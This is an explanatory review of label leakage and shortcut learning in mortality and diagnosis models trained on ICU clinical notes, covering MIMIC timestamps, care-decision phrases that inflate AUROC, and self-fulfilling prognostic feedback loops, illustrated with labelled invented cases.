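# Shortcut learning and label leakage in prediction models trained on clinical notes

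## Clinical notes, prediction models and how they are scored

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that something will happen to a patient, such as death in hospital or a return within 30 days. Many of these models read clinical notes, the free text that doctors, nurses and other staff write about a patient. To build one, researchers collect records of thousands of finished hospital stays, mark each stay with its outcome (the label), and fit a model that connects the text to the label. But staff also write about outcomes, often before they occur. A model can then score well by picking up words that reveal the outcome, which is label leakage, or by exploiting a ward habit that happens to correlate with the outcome, which is shortcut learning. The records were also designed for other purposes. Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in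 Critical Care*, observe that most commercial clinical databases exist to document activity for reporting, liability and billing.

### One invented stay

An invented patient, a woman of 74, enters an intensive care unit (ICU) with pneumonia at 10:00 on a Monday (hour 0). At hour 3 a doctor writes the admission note, with her history, the examination and a plan. Nurses write at hours 9 and 21 that she needs more oxygen and that drugs are holding up her blood pressure. She has a chest CT scan at hour 22, and the radiologist files the report at hour 26. On Wednesday her kidneys fail, and the doctor records it in the daily progress note. At hour 76 two doctors and a social worker meet the family, who ask the team to stop aggressive treatment. At hour 80 a doctor orders comfort care, meaning treatment of pain and breathlessness with no further attempt to prolong life, and the next nursing note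 reads "comfort measures only". She dies at 11:00 on Friday (hour 97). The following week a junior doctor signs the discharge summary, which recounts the whole stay and gives her condition at discharge as "expired".

A model that reads her notes at hour 24 has the admission note and two nursing notes, so it has to base its forecast on how ill she is. At hour 90 it also has notes on the kidney failure, the family meeting and the comfort care order. It will predict death with near certainty and be right, but the staff will have decided on comfort care ten hours earlier. After the stay, the notes also contain the word "expired", which states the outcome the model is meant to predict.

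The prediction time is the moment when the model makes its forecast, and the observation window is the part of the record it receives. Mortality studies usually use the first 24 to 48 hours of an admission as the window, according to *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)* (Goodwin and Demner-Fushman, 2022). CLUE instead gives each note separate labels for death within 24, 48 or 72 hours of its timestamp, and so on up to a year. Under that scheme, the hour-90 nursing note is a positive example for death within 24 hours. Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer for that note counts as prediction.

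### Who writes the notes, and what the timestamps mean

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives hospitals until 24 hours after admission to document a history and physical examination, so an early observation window may contain no admission note. It also requires a discharge summary that includes the outcome of the hospitalization, and allows 30 days after discharge to complete the record. For a model that predicts death in hospital, the discharge summary therefore almost certainly contains the label.

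Nurses write most of the notes in between. *Using natural language processing to identify acute care patients* drew 418,393 notes from MIMIC-III, one of a family of public, de-identified patient databases from a single Boston hospital, leaving out categories such as radiology and pharmacy. Nursing notes made up 70% of the sample, physician notes 23%, and all other notes, including discharge summaries, 7%. The sample also contained death notes, so removing discharge summaries would not remove every statement that a patient died.

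Each note also has the time of the event, the time written on the note (MIMIC's "chart time") and the time at which the author filed it ("store time"). The MIMIC documentation gives the example of a heart rate charted at 04:00 and validated by staff at 04:40. A forty-minute delay rarely matters, but narrative text can lag much further. MIMIC's *discharge* page says that a summary's chart time is not necessarily when its author finished it; the store time usually marks when it was completed and signed.

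*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark in which a model lists a patient's diagnoses at the moment of admission from the emergency department, measured how the choice between chart time and store time affects performance. Its main version includes anything charted by the prediction time. When the researchers restricted radiology reports and laboratory results to those already filed by then, they lost 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results. The model's F1 score, a 0-to-1 summary of precision and recall (both defined below), fell from 0.546 to 0.512. This modest loss came from removing ordinary reports whose writers did not intend to reveal the answer. The invented patient's CT report is one such report, since it falls within the hour-24 window by chart time but not by store time.

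The stricter check is impossible for some notes in MIMIC-III. According to the MIMIC page on its notes table, radiology reports have no store time, and discharge summaries have neither a store time nor a chart time, only a date, which the database records as midnight. If the hospital dates the invented patient's summary to the Friday of her death, its recorded time is midnight on Friday, which is hour 86. A program that keeps every note stamped before hour 90 would then give the model, at hour 90, a document containing the word "expired", seven hours before she died. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) avoids this problem by dropping every note without a chart time. This rule removes all the discharge summaries and, as a side effect, all the reports of electrocardiograms and heart ultrasounds.

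### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients, with 11.5% of adult admissions ending in death in hospital. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and is larger, with 94,458 ICU stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It offers far fewer types of notes, however, because *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports.

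| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Years of care | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 |
| ICU stays | 53,423 (adults) | 94,458 |
| Public notes | 2,083,180, in 15 categories | 331,794 discharge summaries; 2,321,355 radiology reports |
| Nursing and progress notes | Yes | No |
| Time on discharge summaries | Date only | Chart time, usually with store time |

A researcher who wants a narrative of the stay from MIMIC-IV can therefore find it only in the discharge summary, but not every study uses these summaries. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) used MIMIC-IV notes from the whole stay to identify 25 groups of diagnoses, and excluded discharge summaries because they contain those diagnoses.

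That leaves radiology reports, which few patients have early in their stay. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) predicted death using data from the first six hours in the ICU, and included only reports that radiologists had filed by then. Only 19.6% of stays had one, and adding the text to vital signs and laboratory results did not reliably improve the predictions. The team also examined discharge summaries, which they had excluded. In 1,211 stays, a discharge summary had a chart time within the six-hour window, but in 98.6% of those stays the author filed it after the window had closed. Mortality among these patients was 34.85%, compared with 12.02% overall, so the presence of a summary with an early chart time is itself a sign of higher risk of death, regardless of the text.

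Other researchers change what they predict. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) used MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to predict death after discharge, and excluded anyone who died in hospital. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) set the prediction time at the patient's departure or the summary's availability, whichever was later, and counted only deaths on later days. Both are sound uses of a summary. Others return to the older data, as *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* did for its physician notes. These are individual teams' choices, and nobody seems to have counted them across the literature, so it is unclear how much the shortage influences study design. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) used only radiology reports, but it lists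 discharge summaries among the texts that could strengthen its early-warning model, even though they would reveal how the stay ended.

### From text to a probability

The oldest method counts words. Each note becomes a list of counts $x_i$, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a logistic regression gives each word a weight $w_i$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights until $p$ is high for patients who died and low for those who lived. If "expired" occurs almost only in the notes of patients who died, it gets a large weight, which anyone can see in the list of weights.

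Encoders such as ClinicalBERT replace word counts with a neural network that has already processed a large body of clinical text. The network turns a note into a list of numbers that depends on word order and context, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a probability. Fine-tuning means adjusting the network and the classifier together on labelled notes. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT and two similar models on single notes from MIMIC-IV. These encoders accept a limited length of text, so developers cut long notes; Ismukhamedova and colleagues kept 256 word fragments per stay. Whether the most revealing sentence remains depends on where the note is cut. A fine-tuned encoder has no list of word weights to inspect, so researchers need attribution methods, which assign each word a share of the prediction.

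A prompted large language model may need no training on the hospital's data. The researcher gives it the note and a question, such as whether the patient will die within 90 days, and the model answers. Without training on labelled examples from the hospital, it cannot have learned a particular ward's habits from them. It can still use phrases that reveal the outcome, since any competent language model can connect "comfort measures only" with death.

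### Why a random split does not help

Developers fit a model on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, usually after dividing the patients at random. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training patients, but not one that relies on a cue found throughout the database. If "comfort measures only" precedes death in the training set, it also does so in the test set, because the same staff wrote the notes in both, and the cue raises both scores.

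Ismukhamedova and colleagues, like Goodwin and Demner-Fushman, split their data by patient, so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This is good practice, but it addresses near-duplicate records, which *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, treats separately from predictors that reveal the outcome. *bioLeak* also recommends chronological splits where data have a time order. These are difficult with MIMIC because its curators shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy, and MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range for each patient. Even a perfect chronological split would not stop a model from relying on the word "expired", which meant the same thing in 2010 as in 2020.

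### The scores

Six invented patients, two of whom died, show how the usual measures work. The table gives a model's predicted probability of death for each patient, then the same predictions halved, then the original predictions changed only for patient C, whose notes now include a comfort care order.

| Patient | Outcome | Original | Halved | With leaked phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
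| B | Survived | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | Died | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| D | Survived | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| F | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Precision at 0.5 | | 1/2 | undefined | 2/3 |
| Recall at 0.5 | | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.072 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs. The original model orders seven correctly but ranks C, who died, below B, who survived, so its AUROC is 7/8. Precision and recall need a threshold. At 0.5, the model flags A and B. Only A died, so precision is 1/2. The model misses C, the other death, so recall is also 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of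 the two.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among many patients whose predicted risk is 20%, about 20% should die. Six patients are too few to judge calibration properly, but a crude check is to add up the predictions and compare the total with the number of deaths. The original predictions add up to 2.3 deaths and the halved ones to 1.15, and two patients died. Halving does not change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but the Brier score gets worse. The Brier score is the mean of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. On real notes, Wang and colleagues' method cut the Brier score for 30-day mortality from 0.064 to 0.038, while AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.890. Brier scores also depend on how common the outcome is. Predicting 11.5% for every adult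 admission in MIMIC-III would give a Brier score of about 0.102 without using the notes.

All four scores improve in the last column, but the model has become no better at judging illness, and a reader cannot tell this from any of the scores.

### Leakage and shortcuts

Label leakage occurs when a model's input contains information about the outcome that the model would not have, or could not usefully act on, in real use. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a guide to structured records (the coded and numeric part of the chart), distinguishes temporal leaks, which use future data, from outcome leaks, which include the outcome itself among the predictors. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which also uses structured records,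 reports that an earlier version of the model, meant to predict at 48 hours, had received each patient's total length of ICU stay, which is not known until discharge. The new version removes this input and replaces all the earlier results.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but does not reflect what the model is meant to learn, and may fail elsewhere. The hour-90 phrase "comfort measures only" can be both leakage and a shortcut, because it reveals a decision closely tied to the death and lets the model predict that death without assessing the illness. The CT report that reaches the hour-24 model two hours early is leakage but not a shortcut. The model should learn from spreading pneumonia in any hospital, but the report would not be available at hour 24.

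A model can learn a shortcut without leakage. Suppose the nurses who staff the beds for the sickest patients open every note with the same stock phrase. The phrase is legitimately available to the model at hour 9, and it predicts death until the hospital changes its template or another hospital adopts the model. This is a documentation artefact, a feature of how staff write notes rather than of the patient's condition, and no rule about timestamps will remove it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) likewise argues that the standard precautions of filtering by time, dropping discharge summaries and deleting explicit outcome words reduce open leakage but do not systematically deal with indirect cues, or with notes in which staff describe a decision before anyone has formally carried it out.

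## When information in a note counts as leakage

The usual safeguard against leakage is to bar a model from using anything staff recorded after the prediction time. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, call this the "no time machine rule" and argue that it is not enough to prevent leakage. The rule is still worth enforcing, and Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and use each item's store time to decide whether to include it. For the invented patient with pneumonia, this would keep the CT report out of the hour-24 forecast and the discharge summary out of every forecast before her death.

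It would leave in the "comfort measures only" note, which is suspect for another reason. The note records a decision to stop the treatment that was keeping her alive.

### What the time rule lets through

Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, describe a model trained to predict death in hospital from all the data up to the moment of death, an example that Albu and colleagues repeat. The model may learn to predict death whenever a patient's ventilator was turned off in the preceding hour. Ghassemi and colleagues say this commonly happens because patients and families decide to withdraw care at a terminal stage of illness. The model would do well on nearly any measure but have "absolutely no clinical utility", even though it uses only data from before the death. The example relies on a ventilator setting, but a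 nurse may record the same event in a note.

In their other example, which is closer to everyday notes, the label is the final diagnosis and the input includes the doctors' early notes. Those notes may already name the diagnosis as a hypothesis. The model's accuracy would then reflect how often the doctors' final diagnosis matched their early hypothesis, rather than the model's ability to diagnose.

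*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this can matter in structured records. It examined a model from the records company Epic that many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the team included every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

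The 0.62 meets the time rule because every prediction behind it was made before the event. But in 84.8% of the septic stays, doctors had started testing or treating the patient before the patient met the criteria, so many of those predictions came when staff already suspected sepsis.

The gap between 0.62 and 0.47 is only a rough measure of what the doctors' actions contributed. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, and Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn that it changes which patients and time spans the test covers. The drop can also be much smaller. Yang and colleagues cite a later evaluation of an updated Epic model, whose AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluators cut off the data at the first relevant order.

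Researchers also disagree about what "leakage" means. Kamran and colleagues call it label leakage when a model performs better because treatment has already begun. Yang and colleagues reserve "leakage" for information that was unavailable at prediction time, and treat dependence on clinicians' judgement as a separate fault that can persist even when every timestamp is correct. The choice of term matters little, but under the broader definition, whether a phrase counts as leakage depends on what the prediction is for.

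### Cadence, perspective and applicability

Davis and colleagues propose judging a model's inputs by the cadence, perspective and applicability of its predictions. They also accept that some leakage is appropriate, which the time rule cannot allow for.

It is unclear whether the phrase "do not resuscitate" counts as leakage. It instructs staff not to try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. Some patients have had such an order for years, receive full treatment for everything else and go home. For others, it is a step towards comfort care. Ramadan and colleagues found that the billing code for the order was the most important input to one of their mortality models and the second most important to another. Hospitals finalise billing codes only after discharge, so the code would not be available to a model making predictions during the stay, but the phrase may already appear in a note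 written before the prediction.

Cadence is when and how often the model makes a forecast. Suppose a doctor writes the order for the invented patient at hour 78, after the family meeting. A model that runs once, at hour 24, never receives it. If the phrase does appear in another patient's notes by hour 24, the order probably dates from admission or earlier and reflects that patient's age, health and wishes. A model that runs every hour will make about twenty forecasts for the invented patient between the order and her death, and each will count as an easy success if the researchers score forecasts separately.

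Some studies set prediction times by counting backwards from the outcome, which no hospital could do in practice. If the observation window is the 24 hours before death or discharge, the invented patient's window opens at hour 73 and includes the family meeting, the order and the switch to comfort care, but nobody on the ward knows at hour 73 that she has 24 hours left. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, used ICU data on deaths and on low blood potassium to show that researchers have to evaluate models from a reference point that does not depend on the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a related fault, in which researchers cut the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning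 from a ventilator, then mark a patient as a non-case.

A Duke University team that included Balu and Sendak, two of Davis's co-authors, reported making a version of this mistake. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes their model for sepsis in children, which was trained on structured records and had an AUROC of 0.936 on test patients and 0.937 on later ones. The team then ran the model on live data every 15 minutes without showing staff the results. They had expected 2 alarms a day but got about 30, and the model flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

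The cause was the length of the records. The developers had cut each septic child's record at onset, which reduced the average length from 459.6 hours to 39.6, while the other children's stays averaged 77.3 hours. They padded short records with zeros, and a normalisation step inside the network let it detect the amount of padding. The network therefore learned to associate short records with sepsis, but every newly arrived child has a short record. Without that step, the AUROC was 0.782. A model that reads notes could presumably make the same mistake by using the number of notes on file.

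Perspective concerns who receives the prediction and what they already know. The doctor who signed a "do not resuscitate" order learns nothing from a program that uses the order to predict death. A bed manager responsible for 400 patients, who has read none of their notes, might learn a good deal from the same prediction.

Applicability concerns which patients and decisions the forecast is for. If the aim is to warn ICU doctors about patients who need more aggressive treatment, patients whose doctors have agreed to limit treatment are largely outside the target group, and keeping them in the test set adds easy cases. They do belong in it if the aim is to estimate how many people will die in the hospital this week. The phrase must also keep its meaning wherever the hospital uses the model. Where doctors discuss resuscitation with every patient over 75 on admission, many patients with a do-not-resuscitate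 order will survive to discharge, and a model trained at a hospital that uses the order more sparingly will overestimate their risk.

### The dispute over care-decision phrases

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), who work in intensive care, object most bluntly to these phrases in *From Sentiment to Signal*. They regard language close to the outcome as the main source of leakage in studies of ICU notes. In their view, mentions of comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings, transfer arrangements or bereavement support follow from "a decision already taken" rather than predict a death, and a model that detects them "has learned nothing modifiable". They want researchers to remove or flag such text, and to also report results that exclude the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay.

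The argument is clearly convincing at hour 90, when a predicted risk of 0.95 doesn't change what the invented patient's doctors will do. A forecast could have been useful only before hour 76, when the family and the doctors still had to choose.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested whether models add to what clinicians know or merely infer a doctor's existing suspicion from the doctor's actions. They cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely, on average, to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient, and that worry predicted survival better than the test result did.

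Their experiment used very limited structured records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. They gave a neural network each patient's demographic and admission details, plus the items billed on the first calendar day. The bills list tests, drugs and procedures but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared the network's AUROCs with published ones for models that had full records, including notes, from 216,221 patients.

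| Outcome | First-day bills | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

So a record of what the staff did, without their findings, provides most of the predictive performance of the full record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be relying on what doctors already suspect, and that a model should have to beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how such a model could mislead when a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. Even if the test comes back normal, the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. In a note, a phrase like "rule out pulmonary embolism" could have the same effect, because it stays on file after a scan has ruled the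 embolism out.

The comparison is only suggestive. The two sets of models came from different hospitals, and the billing model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 23:30. More importantly, a bill for a drug that supports blood pressure reflects the patient's low blood pressure as well as the doctor's opinion. Bills and laboratory results could each predict death well because both reflect the same illness. The near-match shows that a model can do well on clinicians' actions alone, but not how much the full-record models relied on them.

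The argument for keeping clinicians' judgement in the notes is that clinicians are good at predicting outcomes. Martin-Loeches and Cai themselves cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which ICU doctors predicted death within six months with a C statistic, equivalent here to the AUROC, of 0.76. When the doctors felt confident, it was 0.90. Adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to objective clinical data improved the forecasts. On general wards, nurses' expressed worry had an AUROC of 0.81 by itself, and adding it to a warning score based on vital signs raised the score's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. Staff notice how hard a patient is working to breathe, or how the skin looks, and much of this never reaches the numeric chart, so removing all judgement from the notes would discard much of what makes them useful.

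For some uses, it also does not matter that the staff already know the likely outcome. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest staffing, hospital logistics and prognosis for whole groups of patients. For someone planning beds, "comfort measures only" and "likely home tomorrow" are both excellent evidence of how many will be free the next day. Yang and colleagues likewise accept signals from the care process for sorting patients by risk, provided the hospital uses the model at the same stage of care, and under the same working practices, as when it was tested.

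Leakage is harder to judge in benchmarking, which compares hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. A hospital that admits many people with long-standing "do not resuscitate" orders deserves some allowance for them. But if the adjustment also counts orders that doctors write during the stay, a hospital that gives up on patients too early will appear to have had sicker patients. The adjustment should therefore count the phrase only if it describes the patient on arrival.

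The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Martin-Loeches and Cai want to remove decisions from the notes but keep clinicians' written assessments, and to compare the risk those assessments imply with the risk implied by the patient's measurements, so that staff can take another look when the two disagree. Assessments and decisions are hard to separate in actual notes. At hour 60, a doctor might write that the invented patient "is unlikely to survive this", which is a judgement. At hour 70, the note might include "will meet family re goals of care", which is an assessment and the beginning of a decision, followed later by "comfort measures only". A list of forbidden words will catch the last phrase, but someone has to decide by hand whether to remove the middle one.

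Albu and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by changing the outcome to death or transfer to palliative care (or even contact with a palliative care team), whichever comes first. For the invented patient, the event then happens at hour 80 at the latest, so the hour-90 forecast drops out and the model has to predict before the decision. However, part of the label is now something that staff choose to do. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that with any label of this kind, concern in the notes may prompt the intervention that counts as the outcome, so the model partly predicts the team's plan.

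### How much one phrase can add to the AUROC

The probability calculation below illustrates how much a single care-decision phrase could raise a test score. It uses artificial assumptions, not data from any hospital.

Let $A$ be the AUROC of a model that does not use the phrase. The phrase appears in the notes of a share $p_1$ of the patients who die and a share $p_0$ of those who survive. Suppose the model is then changed to rank every patient with the phrase above every patient without it, and otherwise keeps its original order. Suppose also that the phrase is independent of the original score within each outcome group, so that among both the patients who die and those who survive, the original scores have the same distribution with and without the phrase.

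AUROC is about pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived. There are four kinds of pair.

| Who has the phrase | Share of pairs | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient who died | $p_1(1-p_0)$ | 1 |
| Both | $p_1p_0$ | $A$ |
| Neither | $(1-p_1)(1-p_0)$ | $A$ |
| Only the survivor | $(1-p_1)p_0$ | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives the new AUROC:

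$$A' = p_1(1-p_0) + A\,[\,p_1p_0 + (1-p_1)(1-p_0)\,]$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, with $A = 0.80$, $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.01$. The phrase appears in the notes of 50 patients who die and 9 who survive. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a patient who dies and one who survives. In 44,550 pairs, only the patient who dies has the phrase, and the model now ranks all of these correctly. In 45,000, both patients or neither has the phrase, and the model still ranks 80% correctly, or 36,000 pairs. In the remaining 450, only the survivor has the phrase, and the model ranks them all incorrectly. The total is 80,550 correct pairs out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.895.

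Among the 941 patients without the phrase, the AUROC is still 0.80, so the model has not improved for the patients about whom a doctor might want a forecast.

With these values, the bracket in the formula equals 0.5, so the phrase halves the difference in AUROC between any two models. A model with an AUROC of 0.60 rises to 0.795, while one at 0.90 rises to 0.945. Researchers who compare methods on notes full of such phrases will therefore underestimate the differences between the methods, and the weakest method will gain the most AUROC.

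A phrase less strongly associated with death raises the AUROC less. If the phrase also appears in the notes of 10% of survivors, as "do not resuscitate" might, the new AUROC is 0.85. At 20%, putting every patient with the phrase at the top of the ranking no longer improves the AUROC, though a sensibly trained model would not rank them that way at that point.

The independence assumption is the weak point because doctors tend to write comfort care orders for patients who are visibly dying, and a decent model will already have ranked many of them high. The phrase then corrects the ranking of fewer pairs, so it raises the AUROC by less than 0.095. But the deaths among patients without the phrase are harder to foresee, so the AUROC in that group falls below 0.80. The overall AUROC could be less inflated than in the illustration and still poorly reflect how well the model performs on those patients.

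### Forecasts that help to cause the outcome

So far each death has been a fixed fact for the model to predict, but a decision to stop treatment can help cause the death. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect his quality of life to be extremely poor if he ever regains consciousness. They and the family withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because acting on it led to the death that seems to confirm it.

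Doctors sometimes get such forecasts wrong. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, mentions patients who recovered well after staff delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a good outcome six months later. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding whether to withdraw treatment. This evidence is limited to brain injury and doesn't show how many deaths elsewhere in intensive care followed a mistaken forecast.

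This problem enters the training data through notes. Suppose a doctor writes "poor prognosis", the family agrees to stop treatment, the patient dies, and the developers label the stay as a death. From the text and labels alone, a model cannot distinguish a forecast that would have come true anyway from one that came true because people acted on it. Martin-Loeches and Cai describe notes about such decisions as written after the outcome had become inevitable, and in some cases the decision itself made it inevitable. The C statistic of 0.90 for confident doctors may also partly reflect forecasts that came true this way, if some of those doctors acted on their predictions.

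A model in use can itself create a feedback loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that reserves ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for recipients of stem-cell transplants, so they no longer receive ECMO. More of them die, which makes the prediction look more accurate. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital has no way of noticing.

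Routine monitoring may not catch this. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can be both self-fulfilling, meaning that its AUROC stays the same or rises once people act on its predictions, and harmful, meaning that some group of patients then does worse than before.

In an invented example, a hospital treats 200 patients, 100 of whom are frail. Of the frail patients, 40 survive, as do 80 of the others. A model correctly predicts a survival probability of 0.40 for frail patients and 0.80 for the others, and its AUROC is 0.71 (counting ties as half). The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 0.50. Without treatment, only 10 of the next 100 frail patients survive, which is 30 more deaths than before. The AUROC rises to 0.85 because the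 two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment that everybody used to receive, this always happens when the treatment helps both groups and the hospital withholds it from the group with the worse forecast, regardless of how accurate the model was beforehand. In their simulations, the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 with treatment effects of ordinary size.

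Checking calibration would reveal the change in the example, since the model predicted that 40% of frail patients would survive and 10% did. But calibration would also worsen if doctors used a model's predictions to save patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it changed no outcomes. So a hospital that sees calibration worsen still has to find out whether patients are better or worse off.

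*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving outcomes less weight in later training if earlier forecasts influenced them. This reduces the amount of useful data and requires a record of which decisions the forecasts influenced.

Leaked phrases make the feedback loop more dangerous. Suppose the doctors write in a note that they plan to discuss goals of care with the invented patient's family, and at hour 70 the model raises its estimate of her risk of death because of that sentence. The doctors then treat the new estimate as a second opinion in the meeting, even though much of it comes from their own judgment.

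## Outcome phrases in ICU mortality models

Most researchers who predict death from ICU notes remove the discharge summaries, but other notes also record deaths and treatment decisions. Several teams have looked for the words that raised their models' predicted risk of death. They often published only a short list of words, or the notes of one or two patients, so a study's choice of notes and observation window is sometimes better evidence about leakage than the words it reports.

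### Notes from the whole stay

Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III notes from adults with a single hospital admission. They excluded discharge summaries and anything recorded after the patient left hospital, but kept every other note from the stay, about 26 per patient. They compared the network with a cruder model that reduces the notes to a mixture of 50 topics. The table gives each model's AUROC.

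| Outcome | Topic model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| Death within a year of discharge | 0.790 | 0.853 |

Leakage is likely for deaths in hospital. The notes run up to the death, so the network's input included whatever staff wrote in a patient's last hours, such as a comfort care order. It may also have included statements that the patient had died, if a nurse charted them before the official discharge time. The notes could not contain such statements for patients who left hospital alive, and for those patients the AUROC is about 0.1 lower. The two methods' AUROCs are also closest for deaths in hospital (0.033 apart, against 0.058 and 0.063), as the earlier AUROC calculation would predict if a few phrases were enough to rank many of the pairs correctly. Neither pattern proves leakage, because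 earlier deaths are easier to predict and two AUROCs near 1 cannot be far apart.

The network also scored each sentence, so Grnarova and colleagues could list the sentences that most affected a prediction. They published six, all from one patient. The sentences that lowered the predicted chance of survival describe cancer that has spread to the brain, and the ones that raised it describe normal findings on a chest image. A doctor would use the same facts, but the example comes from the model that predicts death within a year of discharge, so it doesn't show what produced the 0.963.

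Other early teams also excluded discharge summaries, including Jo, Lee and Palaskar (2017) in *Combining LSTM and Latent Topic Modeling for Mortality Prediction* and Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) in *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*. Jo and colleagues designed their network so that its internal units would resemble topics, but the words with the most weight in each unit were mostly typos and rare words. Inspecting a model's weights may therefore reveal little about what it has learned.

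Husmann, Yèche and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data*, found a model using a statement of death. Their network combined MIMIC-III notes with vital signs and laboratory results to estimate, every hour, the patient's chance of dying in the next 24 hours. To see which notes mattered, they examined the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of its input.

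One patient's nursing notes follow the same course as the invented patient's. One note describes an unresponsive patient whose family is waiting for a son to arrive before deciding about resuscitation and the breathing tube. When the network received this note, at hour 63, its estimate diverged from that of a version without notes. Later notes record a do-not-resuscitate order, a family meeting and a switch to comfort care. The last note describes the death and the plan to take the body to the morgue. The network gave this note heavy weight and put the probability of death within 24 hours above 90%. Husmann and colleagues call this leakage. Within the note, the word "mortem" (from "post-mortem") stood out more than "expired".

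Husmann and colleagues had hidden the last note of every stay from the model to prevent this. They do not explain how a hidden note could influence a prediction, and the example may come from a version without that safeguard. Even if the safeguard works, it removes the statement of death but leaves the previous day's record of the switch to comfort care.

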